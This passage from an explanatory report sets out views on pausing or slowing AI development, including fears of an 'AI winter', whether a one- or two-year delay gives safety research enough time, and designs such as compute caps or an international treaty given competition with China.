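Some people fear the opposite of a rebound. The forum user wolajacy, in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, and that a pause would frighten investors and probably bring on an "AI winter" that might never end. KatjaGrace, in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), thinks an extremely long delay in restarting is unlikely, because people probably won't forget about something so valuable. Plans that move compute to customers would make a winter less likely by protecting companies' revenue, but they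 would also add to the backlog by keeping companies buying chips.

### Whether a year or two is enough

The AI Futures Project mainly objects that the milder plans are too short. It thinks safety work needs many years, which is far longer than the American lead over China. Scher and colleagues say that even a five-year halt might not be enough, though it could reduce the risk substantially. Carlsmith is more hopeful about short delays, because he expects the first few years of extra alignment research to be the most valuable.

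The best design depends on how long the slowdown needs to last. If one or two years are enough, a gradually rising cap on compute could achieve most of what is needed, and the United States might manage it alone. If safety takes ten years, a cap in only one country would fail because China would overtake that country, and the backlog of chips could become very large. Lifland wants an international slowdown after an early pause, and would accept either the group's own Plan A or the MIRI treaty. If China refused, he would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead.
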